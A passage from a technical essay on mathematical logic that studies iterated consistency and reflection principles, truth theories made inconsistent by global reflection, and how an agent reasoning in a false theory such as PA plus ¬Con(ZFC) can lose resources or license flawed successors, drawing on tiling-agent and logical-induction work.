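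The theorem does not extend down to 1Con. Pakhomov and Walsh construct a computable chain of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves the 1-consistency of the next. The n-th theory includes the statement that some number p codes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in a certain sound fragment of PA, and that 1Con can be iterated p − n times over a weak base theory. No such p exists, but the theory is Σ1-sound for much the same reason as V1. In any model of the theory, p must be non-standard, and counting down from a non-standard number by ones never reaches 0.

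Those theories are false at the Σ2 level, but a chain of 1Con endorsements can also be sound. Łełyk and Walsh modify Visser's definition to search for a false Σm theorem instead of a contradiction. For m = 1, this gives a chain that a program can list. All its theories are 1-consistent, so the axioms 1Con(C(n+1)) are true, and over PA the theories are sound.

### Chains that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Volodya Shavrukov each asked whether the theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh still holds for sequences that a program could compute only with an oracle, such as one that determines whether any given program halts. According to Łełyk and Walsh, the answer depends on how a formula defines the sequence.

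The formula may define the relation "x is an axiom of C(n)". For 2-consistency, no Σ1 formula of this kind defines an endless chain, so no program can list such a chain. A Π1 formula does define one. A program can then eventually reject any sentence that is not an axiom of C(n), but it cannot in general confirm one that is. With a halting oracle, it could do both.

Alternatively, the formula may assign to each n a program that lists the axioms of C(n), with each theory proving that whatever program comes next lists a 2-consistent theory. No Σ2 formula defines such a chain, so no program with a halting oracle can compute one. A Π2 formula does define one, so a program with an oracle for Σ2 questions can compute it. Similar results hold for k-consistency with k above 2.

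The theories in these more complex chains can all be sound. Each has a computable axiomatisation, so an agent that runs as a program could hold any one of them, but it could not generate the sequence.

### What an agent could infer from a chain

Suppose an agent finds that each of the first hundred theories in a chain proves uniform reflection for the next. Visser's sequence fits this evidence, but so does a finite chain of sound theories that starts with PA plus a hundred rounds of uniform reflection and drops one round at each step. The agent therefore cannot tell from the hundred endorsements whether the theories are sound. That depends on whether the chain ends, which for Visser's sequence is the question of whether ZF is inconsistent, and A(0) proves the wrong answer to it.

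If the agent learned from elsewhere that a computable chain was endless, what it could conclude would depend on the endorsement.

| What each theory proves about the next | Can all the theories be sound? | What follows if the chain is endless |
|---|---|---|
| Con | yes | nothing about soundness |
| Con, and PA proves that every link holds | no | every theory is inconsistent |
| 1Con | yes | nothing about soundness |
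| 2Con or uniform reflection | no | every theory proves a false Σ2 sentence |

For 2Con and uniform reflection, the agent cannot learn from any consistent theory in the chain that the chain is endless. Such a theory proves that its successor is 2-consistent. If it also proved that all the later links hold, it would prove D, which PA refutes.

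## Truth theories that reflection makes inconsistent

Every failure so far has come from a false arithmetical axiom or a badly chosen ordering. Global reflection adds another risk because the agent needs a truth predicate to state "everything my theory proves is true". The axioms for that predicate can cause a contradiction even when all the theory's arithmetic is correct.

The first round over PA is safe. Suppose the agent adds a truth predicate for arithmetical sentences, compositional axioms for it, and the axiom that every theorem of PA is true. Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, cites a theorem of Henryk Kotlarski and Smoryński that the resulting theory proves exactly the arithmetical sentences provable from PA by finitely many rounds of uniform reflection, all of which are true.

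But the new theory also has theorems that contain the word "true", and its truth predicate does not apply to them. To endorse the whole theory, the agent can either let the predicate apply to sentences that contain it or add a new predicate for each level. Halbach gives an example of each approach. In both, the theory proves no false arithmetical sentences, but adding reflection makes it inconsistent. He uses these examples to ask whether accepting a reasonable theory could commit someone to a contradiction.

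### One predicate for the whole language

Halbach's first example starts from a theory RL(0). Its language is that of arithmetic plus a predicate Tr, and it has the axioms of PA with induction extended to formulas containing Tr. It also has three axioms that cover every sentence of this language, including those that contain Tr:

- ¬φ is true if and only if φ is not true.
- "φ and ψ" is true if and only if φ and ψ are both true.
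- "For every x, φ(x)" is true if and only if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true.

Halbach finds this theory reasonable. It is a natural setting for proving that logic is sound, because induction on the length of proofs shows that every sentence provable by pure logic (without identity) is true.

RL(0) is conservative over PA for arithmetical sentences. The three axioms do not settle which atomic sentences are true, so we can count all of them as true, even 0 = 1. We then work out the truth value of any other sentence from "not" and "and", ignoring its quantifiers. A program can compute these values, so a formula of arithmetic defines the resulting predicate, and PA proves that the predicate satisfies the three axioms. Replacing Tr with this formula throughout an RL(0)-proof of an arithmetical sentence gives a PA-proof of the same sentence.

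Let RL(n+1) be RL(n) plus the axiom "every sentence that RL(n) proves is true", and let RL(ω) be the union of all the finite stages. The first round of reflection corrects how the truth predicate applies to arithmetical sentences. RL(0) proves that 0 is not equal to 1, so RL(1) proves that "0 = 1" is not true, and it handles every other atomic arithmetical sentence the same way. The three axioms extend this to compound sentences, so for each arithmetical φ, RL(1) proves that φ is true if and only if φ. Every round of global reflection therefore includes uniform reflection for arithmetical formulas.

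No finite stage proves a false arithmetical sentence. To see this, let S0 be the set of sentences that count as true under the crude interpretation above, and let S(n+1) be the set of sentences that hold of the ordinary numbers when "true" means "in S(n)". RL(0) holds when "true" means "in S0", so all its theorems are in S1. RL(1) therefore holds when "true" means "in S1", and in general RL(n) holds when "true" means "in S(n)". All these interpretations use the ordinary numbers, so the arithmetical theorems of each RL(n) are true. A proof in RL(ω) uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some RL(n). RL(ω) is therefore arithmetically sound too.

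But the meaning of "true" changes from one round to the next. Let λ be a liar sentence, which PA proves equivalent to "λ is not true". Then λ is in S(n+1) exactly when it is not in S(n), so the sets S(n) never stabilize.

### McGee's argument

In *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985), Vann McGee showed that a broad family of truth theories is ω-inconsistent. His theorem applies to RL(ω), and one round of global reflection is enough for the main part of the argument.

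For any sentence γ, let γ0 be γ, and let γ(n+1) be the sentence "γn is true". So γ2 is "'γ is true' is true". The usual method for building self-referential sentences gives a γ that PA proves equivalent to "some γn is not true". Let A be the sentence "every γn is true", so that PA proves γ equivalent to not-A. The following argument works in RL(1).

1. Suppose A. Then γ0 is true, and γ0 is γ.
2. RL(0) proves that γ implies not-A, so by global reflection this implication is true. Since γ is true, not-A is true. By the negation axiom, A is not true.
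3. But by A, every γ(n+1) is also true. Since γ(n+1) is the sentence "γn is true", all the sentences "γ0 is true", "γ1 is true" and so on are true. By the quantifier axiom, "every γn is true" is itself true. This sentence is A, which contradicts step 2.
4. So A is false, and γ holds.

RL(1) thus proves γ, and it also proves that some γn is not true. RL(2) then proves "γ is true", which is γ1, RL(3) proves γ2, and so on. RL(ω) therefore proves, for each particular n, that γn is true, but it also proves that some γn is not true. It is therefore ω-inconsistent, so no choice of meaning for "true" makes all its axioms hold of the ordinary numbers.

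The next theory, RL(ω+1), is inconsistent. PA can formalise the argument in the previous paragraph, so it proves that RL(ω) proves γn for every n. When the agent adds "every sentence that RL(ω) proves is true", it can conclude that every γn is true, which RL(1) already refuted. The agent started from a theory with no false arithmetic and used the ordinary notation for ω, so neither of the earlier explanations for an inconsistency applies.

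Uniform reflection for RL(ω) leads to the same contradiction, because it lets the agent infer "every γn is true" from "for every n, RL(ω) proves that γn is true". Halbach describes uniform reflection as a formal version of the ω-rule, which infers "for every x, φ(x)" from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, uses the ω-rule to connect McGee's theorem with Löb's. Call φ ω-true if φ, "φ is true", "'φ is true' is true" and so on are all true. With the ω-rule, ω-truth satisfies the three conditions on Prov from which Gödel's and Löb's theorems follow. The truth axioms also prove that 0 = 1 is not ω-true. This is a consistency statement for ω-truth, and by Löb's theorem a consistent theory cannot prove it.

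RL(ω) is closely related to a well-known theory of truth called FS, after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. FS has two rules. The first allows an agent to infer "φ is true" after proving φ, and the second allows the reverse. Halbach identifies RL(ω) with FS without the second rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) counts FS's thoroughly classical character as a virtue and its ω-inconsistency as a drawback. *Revision Revisited* (Horsten, Leigh and Leitgeb, 2012) argues that FS is ultimately unattractive as a theory of truth. The problems it describes relate to the fact that reflection principles cannot be added to FS naturally.

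An agent that starts from RL(0) and uses only uniform reflection avoids this problem. When "true" means "in S0", RL(0) holds, and so does every uniform reflection axiom for it, including those for formulas that contain Tr. The argument that reflection preserves soundness then works for all later rounds along any well-founded ordering. Global reflection is different because "true" must apply to all the theorems of RL(0), and S0 does not contain some of them, such as "0 is not equal to 1".

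### A separate predicate for each level

Halbach considers whether the trouble comes from letting a truth predicate apply to sentences that contain it. Tarski's alternative is a hierarchy of typed predicates, where the first applies to arithmetical sentences, the second to sentences that may also contain the first, and so on. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2019), in *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth*, study such hierarchies extended along the ordinals. Adding reflection to theories of these predicates gives much stronger theories, some of which interpret substantial parts of the theory of sets of numbers.

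The hierarchy in Halbach's second example, IRT, runs in the opposite direction. Its predicates are Tr0, Tr1, Tr2 and so on, and each applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers. For example, Tr0 applies to sentences that contain Tr1 or Tr5. All the predicates apply to arithmetical sentences and satisfy the compositional axioms. No predicate applies to sentences that contain it, so the typing is strict, but the hierarchy has no lowest level, just as Visser's sequence of theories has no lowest theory.

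IRT proves no false arithmetical sentences. Any proof in IRT uses the axioms for only finitely many truth predicates, say Tr0 to Tr9. We can let Tr10, Tr11 and so on apply to nothing, then define Tr9 as truth for the sentences it covers, and do the same for Tr8 and so on down to Tr0. Under this interpretation, every axiom in the proof is true of the standard natural numbers.

Visser showed in 1989 that no interpretation over the standard natural numbers works for all the levels at once. Halbach derives from Visser's work that IRT is inconsistent with global reflection for IRT>0, the part of IRT without Tr0. A version of Stephen Yablo's paradox shows why. We can construct sentences Y1, Y2, Y3 and so on such that, for each k, PA proves that Yk is equivalent to "for every j above k, Yj is not true_k". Here "true_k" stands for the predicate Trk. Each sentence mentions only later sentences, and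 the typing rules allow all of them.

Suppose the agent adds "every sentence of its language that IRT>0 proves is true_0".

1. Whenever k is less than j, IRT>0 proves "Yj is true_k if and only if Yj". PA can verify this for all k and j together, so by global reflection these equivalences are all true_0. Hence "Yj is true_k" is true_0 if and only if Yj is true_0.
2. By the compositional axioms for Tr0, it follows that Yk is true_0 if and only if no later Yj is true_0.
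3. Suppose some Yk is true_0. Then no later sentence is true_0. In particular, no sentence after Y(k+1) is true_0, so by step 2 Y(k+1) is true_0, which is a contradiction.
4. So none of the sentences is true_0. But then no sentence after Y1 is true_0, so by step 2 Y1 is true_0, which is again a contradiction.

Without reflection, IRT proves the equivalences in step 1 for each particular pair of numbers, but not the general statement. Uniform reflection for IRT lets us prove the general statement, so it also produces a contradiction.

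Compositional truth axioms with full induction prove global reflection for PA, but not for IRT>0. Halbach explains that PA's axioms fall under finitely many schemes, whereas IRT>0 has separate axioms for infinitely many predicates. An agent can therefore add compositional truth to IRT>0 without contradiction, which gives IRT, but it cannot add global reflection. Adding compositional truth with full induction is enough to make U0 inconsistent, because those axioms prove that PA is consistent.

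### When uniform reflection misses the fault

Some theories become inconsistent only when global reflection is added. Fischer, Nicolai and Horsten (2017), in *Iterated Reflection over Full Disquotational Truth*, discuss theories based on Saul Kripke's account of truth. Kripke's construction starts with true atomic sentences of arithmetic. It adds a sentence once its parts determine that it is true, and adds "φ is true" once it has added φ. The process ends at a fixed point, a set of sentences that contains φ exactly when it contains "φ is true". A consistent fixed point contains neither the liar sentence λ nor its negation, so it does not contain "λ or not-λ" either.

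The best-known axiomatic version is KF, named after Kripke and Feferman, which describes these fixed points from outside, using classical logic. It therefore proves "λ or not-λ", although this sentence is not true in any consistent fixed point. Fischer et al. point out that such a theory is unsound with respect to its own notion of truth.

Uniform reflection does not reveal this. If we read "true" as "in the fixed point" for a given consistent fixed point, the axioms of KF and all the uniform reflection axioms hold of the ordinary numbers. A short argument in the paper shows that global reflection rules out every consistent fixed point. PA proves that either λ holds and λ is not true, or not-λ holds and λ is true. By global reflection, this disjunction is true, and by KF's axioms one of its halves is true.

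- If the first half is true, then λ is true and so is "λ is not true". In KF, the truth of "λ is not true" implies that not-λ is true.
- If the second half is true, then not-λ is true and so is "λ is true". In KF, the truth of "λ is true" implies that λ is true.

Either way, both λ and its negation are true. Some versions of KF have an axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true. Global reflection makes those versions inconsistent in the first round, while uniform reflection never does.

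The two kinds of reflection coincide in the weaker logic that Fischer and his co-authors use, Basic De Morgan logic. This logic does not assume "φ or not-φ" for every sentence, and so allows an agent to pass freely between φ and "φ is true". They state both kinds of reflection as rules and prove that, for any theory containing their basic truth principles, adding one rule gives the same theory as adding the other. If the theory proves φ, global reflection gives "φ is true", and the truth principles then give φ, as uniform reflection would. Conversely, if the theory proves φ, it also proves "φ is true", so uniform reflection gives "φ is true", as global reflection would. This converse argument fails for KF, because KF proves "λ or not-λ" without proving that this sentence is true.

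Arithmetical sentences still obey classical logic in this setting, so the agent gives up "φ or not-φ" only for some sentences about truth. PKF, the natural counterpart of KF in the weaker logic, proves less transfinite induction than KF. But Fischer and colleagues show that an agent can start from the basic truth principles, recover all the principles of PKF in two rounds of a suitable reflection rule, and reach the strength of KF with further rounds.

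### Correct arithmetic and a faulty notion of truth

Unlike U0, V1 and W, the theories in this section do not need a false arithmetical axiom for reflection to make them inconsistent. A theory that proves no false arithmetical sentence is consistent with all the true ones taken together, so an agent that starts from RL(ω) or IRT can add Con, 1Con, 2Con and so on in any round without proving a contradiction or a false arithmetical sentence. Uniform reflection for arithmetical formulas is also safe, because its axioms are true arithmetical sentences.

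Full local reflection is also safe, even for sentences that contain a truth predicate, by the argument used for V1. The next table compares the kinds of reflection when applied to such sentences.

| Theory | Local reflection | Uniform reflection | Global reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL(0) | no harm | no harm | collapse just after the finite rounds |
| RL(ω) | no harm | collapse in round 1 | collapse in round 1 |
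| IRT | no harm | collapse in round 1 | collapse in round 1 |
| KF, with no sentence true together with its negation | no harm | no harm | collapse in round 1 |

RL(0) and this version of KF stay consistent under uniform reflection because each has an interpretation of "true" that makes all its axioms hold in the standard natural numbers. RL(ω) and IRT have no such interpretation. The usual argument that adding reflection to a sound theory keeps it sound depends on "true" having one fixed meaning. In RL(0), each round of global reflection changes that meaning, and in KF, global reflection applies "true" to theorems that are not true in Kripke's sense.

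This also affects what the agent can keep if it gives up its truth axioms before reflection makes its theory inconsistent. The arithmetical theorems of RL(ω) are all true, so the agent can keep them when it discards the truth predicate. An agent that starts from W has a false arithmetical axiom, and discarding a truth predicate would not remove it.

But an axiom about truth can also introduce false arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McGee's 1992 result that if PA neither proves nor refutes an arithmetical sentence ψ, then some consistent axiom of the form "φ is true if and only if φ" decides ψ. To get an axiom that proves ψ, one can choose φ so that PA proves it equivalent to "φ is true if and only if ψ". Rearranging this equivalence makes "φ is true if and only if φ" equivalent to ψ. If ψ is ¬Con(ZFC), an agent that adds this seemingly trivial axiom to PA accepts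 the false axiom of W, and it will drift when it endorses its theory.

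## An agent that acts on a flawed theory

False theorems have practical consequences when an agent uses its theory to make decisions. Suppose an agent pays for a project when it finds a proof in its theory that the project will succeed. If it reasons in W = PA + ¬Con(ZFC), it can lose money without limit, and endorsing its own reasoning makes the losses larger.

### Waiting for a contradiction in ZFC

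In this invented example, a machine checks a billion numbers a day, in order, looking for one that codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1. The agent pays 1 unit a day to keep the machine running and receives 1,000 units if the search succeeds. Its rule is to keep paying for any search that its theory proves will succeed. Assume again that ZFC is consistent, so the search never ends.

W has "ZFC is inconsistent" as an axiom, so the agent pays every day. After 1,000 days it has paid 1,000 units and received nothing, and a success the next day would still leave it with a net loss of 1 unit. After 10,000 days it has lost 10,000 units, ten times the prize. An agent that follows the same rule but reasons in PA never pays, because PA does not prove that the search succeeds.

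W does not prove that the search succeeds by any particular date, so the agent has no date to wait for. For example, "The search succeeds by day 5,000" is a claim about the first five trillion numbers. It is false, as is the same claim for any other date. W refutes false bounded claims, as U0 does, and since W is consistent, it does not also prove them.

The agent's daily observations never refute its belief either. At the end of day n, the agent learns that none of the first n billion numbers codes a contradiction. W already proves this, so adding it changes nothing. The theory is still consistent and proves that the search succeeds, so the agent concludes that success will come after day n.

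The agent's rule ignores whether the fees will exceed the prize. A more careful agent would pay only if W proved that it would come out ahead. This agent would refuse the original contract, because coming out ahead requires success before day 1,000, which W does not prove. But it would accept a contract under which a successful search also refunds all the fees. W then proves that an agent that never stops paying gains 1,000 units overall, and that stopping on a given day is never better. If the search has succeeded by then, the result is the same, and if it hasn't, the agent loses its fees. So the careful agent never stops, and it too is down 10,000 units after 10,000 days.

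An agent that reasons in V1 avoids this loss. V1 is Σ1-sound, so every search it proves will succeed does succeed, though perhaps after a very long time. V1's error would affect other decisions. For example, the agent might buy insurance against the program r running forever on some input, although r halts on every input.

### What endorsement adds to the bill

After each endorsement round, the agent is willing to pay for new searches. W neither proves nor refutes that q, the program built from Smoryński's sentence σ, halts. While the agent relies on W alone, it declines an offer of 1,000 units when q halts in exchange for a fee of 1 unit a day until then. After adding Con(W), it proves that q halts and accepts the offer, but it pays the fee forever because q never halts.

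By Smoryński's theorem, every later round adds at least one more program of this kind. Suppose the agent goes through ten rounds and accepts one such offer after each. It now pays 11 units a day, including one for the original search, and loses 110,000 units in 10,000 days, compared with 10,000 without the endorsements.

If the agent starts from U0 and adds Con(U0), its theory collapses into inconsistency and proves both that every project succeeds and that every project fails. The rule then permits any project, and what the agent does depends on which proofs it finds first.

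### Licensing a successor

The agent may also hand over its work to later versions of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, such as achieving a goal. Building a successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof that the successor's actions will meet that criterion too. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

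If the successor follows the same rule, its parent needs to know that whenever the successor's theory proves that an action achieves the goal, the action does achieve it. This is a reflection principle for the successor's theory. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent parent from proving this principle for its own theory, which is known as the Löbian obstacle.

A parent that has endorsed W can get past the obstacle once. It reasons in S1 = W + RFN(W), which proves the reflection principle for W, so it can license a successor that reasons in W. Uniform reflection lets the parent cover all possible actions with one axiom. This matters because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted trust that does not depend on predicting what the successor will do, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust*.

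The agent already believed that the search would succeed. After the endorsement, it also believes that W's proofs about actions are reliable, so it licenses a successor that will keep paying for the search. An agent that has gone through a hundred rounds can license a successor with 99, which can license one with 98, and so on down to W. The successors lose the false halting claims that the rounds added, but they all keep ¬Con(ZFC), so all 101 versions pay for the original search.

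The parent could get rid of the error by accident. W proves that PA proves ¬Con(ZFC), so the parent expects a successor that reasons in PA to find a proof that the search succeeds and then pay for the search. In fact, PA has no such proof. A parent that chose this successor, perhaps because PA has a simpler list of axioms, would replace itself with a sound agent while expecting that agent to reach the same conclusions about the search in the long run.

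In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) responds to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff by adding to PA a predicate for what an agent may assert. Any such system that is arithmetically sound "effectively verifies its own soundness", but this guarantee does not cover a system that contains W, because W is unsound. Weaver also considers having an agent that cannot affirm its theory's soundness obtain the other agent's proof and check it line by line. This would not help here, because the successor's proof that the search succeeds can be a single line, the axiom ¬Con(ZFC), which the parent accepts.

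The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* interprets Löb's theorem as a reminder that a logical agent cannot claim a priori that its own reasoning is sound. On this view, the parent needs a reason to trust W's axioms before it adds RFN(W), and the proof it then gives for the licence does not provide one.

The same problem affects agents that rewrite their own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design that rewrites itself only after an internal search finds a suitable proof. A Gödel machine that used W could prove that it would gain 1,000 units by rewriting itself to pay for the refundable search forever.

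### A learner that assigns probabilities

Besides using its theory's theorems, an agent could assign probabilities to sentences it has neither proved nor refuted, and revise them as it finds more proofs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to do this, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one way to assign such probabilities.

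Their logical inductor works like a stock market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the price Pₙ(φ) is the inductor's probability for φ on day n. Meanwhile, a slow process reveals the theorems of a chosen theory. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy a program can compute in polynomial time from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The method works for every theory whose axioms a program can list. The theorems about the inductor's beliefs assume that the theory is consistent but not that it is sound, so they apply to W.

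The inductor's probability for "ZFC is inconsistent" tends to 1, as it does for every theorem of W. If the price stayed below $1 by some fixed amount, a trader could buy a share every day once the axiom had appeared. Each share would pay $1 in every case consistent with W, so the trader's profits would grow without limit.

Yet the inductor also comes to expect that no one will find a contradiction. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let φₙ be the sentence "ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1 if ZFC is consistent. The theorem covers every consistent theory with a computable list of axioms, even one stronger than the theory the inductor uses.

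The second belief arises because each φₙ is a true bounded statement, which W proves by a finite calculation. The calculation may take far longer than n days, but φₙ is quick to write down because it only has to name f(n). If the price of φₙ on day n repeatedly fell below 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above 0, a trader could buy one share, wait for the calculation to finish, collect at least ε in profit and then do the same with a later φₙ. The inductor must prevent this, so its price for φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if W proves φₙ only much later.

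The two beliefs do not contradict each other. In the limit, the inductor's probabilities form a distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of W. Every such extension includes the statement that ZFC has a contradiction and, for each ordinary number k, the statement that no contradiction has k or fewer symbols. The inductor therefore ends up giving probability 1 to there being a contradiction but probability 0 to every particular length for the shortest one, which reflects the ω-inconsistency of W.

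### Whether the learner stops paying

A logical inductor does not make decisions, so suppose that an agent uses its prices to decide whether to pay for the search. Under the original contract, without refunds, let p be the probability on day n that the search succeeds within the next 1,000 days. If it does, the agent gains at most 999 units from now on. Otherwise, paying for even one more day loses at least 1 unit, because the fees for a longer wait exceed the prize. The expected gain from continuing is therefore at most

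999p − (1 − p) = 1,000p − 1.

This is negative once p falls below 0.001. The claim that the agent will succeed within the next 1,000 days is also bounded and false, so p tends to 0 as n grows, and from some day on the agent refuses to pay. It still believes that ZFC is inconsistent, but it has learned not to expect the contradiction in time to make a profit. The theorem does not establish how soon this happens, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how quickly the prices converge.

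This agent still keeps paying forever under the refundable contract if it evaluates the plan of never stopping by the probability that the search eventually succeeds. That probability tends to 1, so the plan appears to gain almost 1,000 units. For any fixed number of extra days, the agent eventually expects that paying for those days and then stopping is worse than stopping immediately, but it expects never stopping to be better than both.

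The inductor can also rely on W to a limited extent without drifting. For any computable f, the probability it assigns to W having no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. W neither proves nor refutes the full statement Con(W) or "q halts", so the inductor's limiting probability for each is strictly between 0 and 1.

If the agent conditions the inductor's probabilities on Con(W), the drift returns. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning an inductor for W on a sentence gives an inductor for W plus that sentence. W + Con(W) proves the false claim that q halts, so the probability of that claim given Con(W) tends to 1. The next table shows the limiting probabilities for three theories. In the rows with f(n), it gives the limit of the probability on day n.

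| Sentence | PA | W | W + Con(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC has a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZFC is inconsistent | between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q halts within f(n) steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q halts | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | 1 |

Logical inductors also trust their future probabilities. Roughly, if an inductor conditions on later giving φ a probability above 95%, its current probability for φ is at least about 95%. This theorem also requires only that the theory be consistent. An inductor for W therefore treats its growing confidence that ZFC is inconsistent as a good reason to believe that it is.

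Demski and colleagues prove a related result about an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent uses its initial probabilities to choose a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. They assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour that does not, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, and the proof does not require those beliefs to be accurate. An agent that starts out almost certain that ZFC is inconsistent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions, keep paying for the refundable search and see nothing to gain from changing its code.

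## What the agent can detect from inside

An agent that reasons in W can continue a hopeless search forever without finding a reason to stop. An agent that starts from U0 and adds Con(U0) can derive a contradiction after one round. The table below compares the flawed theories under three endorsements, over the finite rounds only. The entries hold if ZFC is consistent and, for X, also Σ1-sound. "Neither" means neither collapse nor drift.

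The family Mk in the table is new. Mk is PA plus the false axiom that k rounds of uniform reflection, starting from PA, lead to an inconsistent theory. By the argument used for W, after each round an agent that starts from Mk has the theory it would have had starting from PA, plus the false axiom. It reaches a contradiction in round k + 1, when uniform reflection proves that the theory after round k is consistent.

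| Theory | Lowest false theorem | Con | Local reflection | Uniform reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U0 | Σ1 | collapse in round 1 | collapse in round 1 | collapse in round 1 |
| Uk, k ≥ 1 | Σ1 | drift for k rounds, collapse in round k + 1 | collapse in round 1 | collapse in round 1 |
| Mk, k ≥ 1 | Σ1 | drift in every round | drift in every round | drift for k rounds, collapse in round k + 1 |
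| W, and A(0) from Visser's sequence | Σ1 | drift in every round | drift in every round | drift in every round |
| Vn, n ≥ 1 | Σn+1 | neither | neither | collapse in round 1 |
| X | Σ2 | neither | neither | neither |
| RL(ω) and IRT | none in arithmetic | neither | neither | collapse in round 1 |

The agent can recognise only a collapse, although someone who knew every arithmetical truth could tell these outcomes apart. It cannot detect drift because drift consists of false claims that programs halt, and no calculation refutes such a claim. W drifts in every round and X never does, but an agent that starts from W, X or PA never finds a contradiction.

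### The search for a contradiction

A program can list the theorems of S0, S1, S2 and so on, dividing its time so that it keeps returning to each theory. If one of these theories is inconsistent, the program eventually finds a proof of 0 = 1 in it. The agent can also look for a proof in S(j) that S(j) is inconsistent. Such a proof shows that S(j+1) will be inconsistent if the agent adds Con(S(j)), though S(j) itself may still be consistent.

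The agent cannot compute how long to wait for a contradiction. For any program p, let H(p) be PA plus the axiom "p never halts, or PA is inconsistent". U0 proves this axiom, so H(p) is part of U0 and is consistent whether or not p halts. If p never halts, the axiom is true, H(p) is sound, and the loop never produces a contradiction. If p does halt, PA proves that it does, so H(p) proves that PA is inconsistent. H(p) then has the same theorems as U0 and becomes inconsistent in the first round. If the agent could compute a deadline for finding a contradiction in that round, it could wait until the deadline and learn whether p halts, which no program can do for every p.

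The same difficulty arises before any endorsement. *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012) points out that T proves φ exactly when T + ¬φ is inconsistent, so a program that could decide consistency could also decide what any theory with a computable list of axioms proves.

When a contradiction appears, the agent cannot tell from it which axiom is false. After one round from U0, the agent has the axioms ¬Con(PA) and Con(U0), and withdrawing either one restores consistency. Withdrawing ¬Con(PA) leaves a sound theory, while withdrawing Con(U0) returns the agent to U0.

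Logicians have studied reasoners that withdraw axioms. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) models a mathematician who chooses axioms by trial and error. *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* uses Robert Jeroslow's experimental logics, in which a program determines which sentences the reasoner accepts at each time, so any trigger for a change must be mechanical. Kaså's *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* defines what it means for a sentence to be provable "in the long run" when axioms are added and withdrawn. If contradictions are the only trigger, an agent that starts from W never withdraws ¬Con(ZFC).

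### A theory for every Π2 question

No program can decide whether a theory is Σ1-sound, meaning that it proves no false halting claims, even if we promise that the theory is consistent.

Every Π2 question about a number e asks whether each number x has some y for which R(e, x, y) fails, where R is a relation that a program can decide. For example, let R(e, x, y) mean that program e is still running on input x after y steps. The question is then whether e halts on every input. Let T(e) be PA plus, for each x, the axiom

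"there is some y with ¬R(e, x, y), or PA is inconsistent".

1. Every axiom of T(e) follows from ¬Con(PA), so T(e) is part of U0. It is therefore consistent.
2. If every x has such a y, PA proves the first half of each axiom by a finite calculation. T(e) then has the same theorems as PA, so it is sound.
3. If some x has no such y, both halves of its axiom are false. The axiom is a disjunction of two Σ1 sentences and so amounts to a Σ1 sentence itself. T(e) therefore proves a false Σ1 sentence.

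So T(e) is Σ1-sound exactly when the answer to the Π2 question is yes, and every Π2 question therefore reduces to Σ1-soundness. Σ1-soundness is also a Π2 property, because it means that for every proof in T of a Σ1 sentence, there is a witness to that sentence. It is therefore Π2-complete.

When R is the halting example, this construction produces several theories from earlier sections. If e ignores its input and halts at once, T(e) is equivalent to PA. If e searches for a contradiction in PA(k), T(e) is equivalent to Uk. If e searches for a contradiction in ZFC, T(e) is equivalent to W, because an inconsistency in PA would also be one in ZFC. A general test for Σ1-soundness would have to distinguish these theories and also decide whether each program halts on every input.

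In *1-Consistency and the Diamond*, Boolos (1985) proves that the set of sentences 1-consistent with PA is Π2-complete. He translates each Π2 question into a Π2 sentence stating that the answer is yes. If that sentence is false, PA may refute it, so some of the theories formed by adding these sentences to PA are inconsistent. Adding "or PA is inconsistent" to each sentence keeps all the theories consistent, and it shows that deciding 1-consistency is just as hard for consistent theories with a single axiom beyond PA.

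The construction also works at higher levels. If ψ is a Πn+1 sentence, with n at least 1, then PA plus "ψ, or PA is inconsistent" is Σn-sound exactly when ψ is true. Knowing that a theory is Σ1-sound would not make it easy to check whether it is Σ2-sound. If ψ is Π3, then PA plus "ψ, or PA is not 1-consistent" is part of V1, so all its halting claims are true, but it is Σ2-sound only if ψ is true.

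### Verdicts the agent may revise

The agent could settle for a test that reports "consistent" until the agent finds a contradiction, and "inconsistent" from then on. This test changes its verdict at most once and always ends up right, although the agent never knows whether a verdict of "consistent" is final.

*Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam 1965) shows that such procedures decide exactly the properties that are both Σ2 and Π2. A procedure may change its verdict a finite number of times, and it gives no signal when the last change has occurred. Σ1-soundness is Π2-complete and therefore not Σ2, so no such procedure decides it.

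We can also show this directly by building, for any given procedure, a theory on which it fails. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program e that, on input x, simulates the procedure's examination of T(e) from stage x onwards and halts at the first verdict of "not Σ1-sound".

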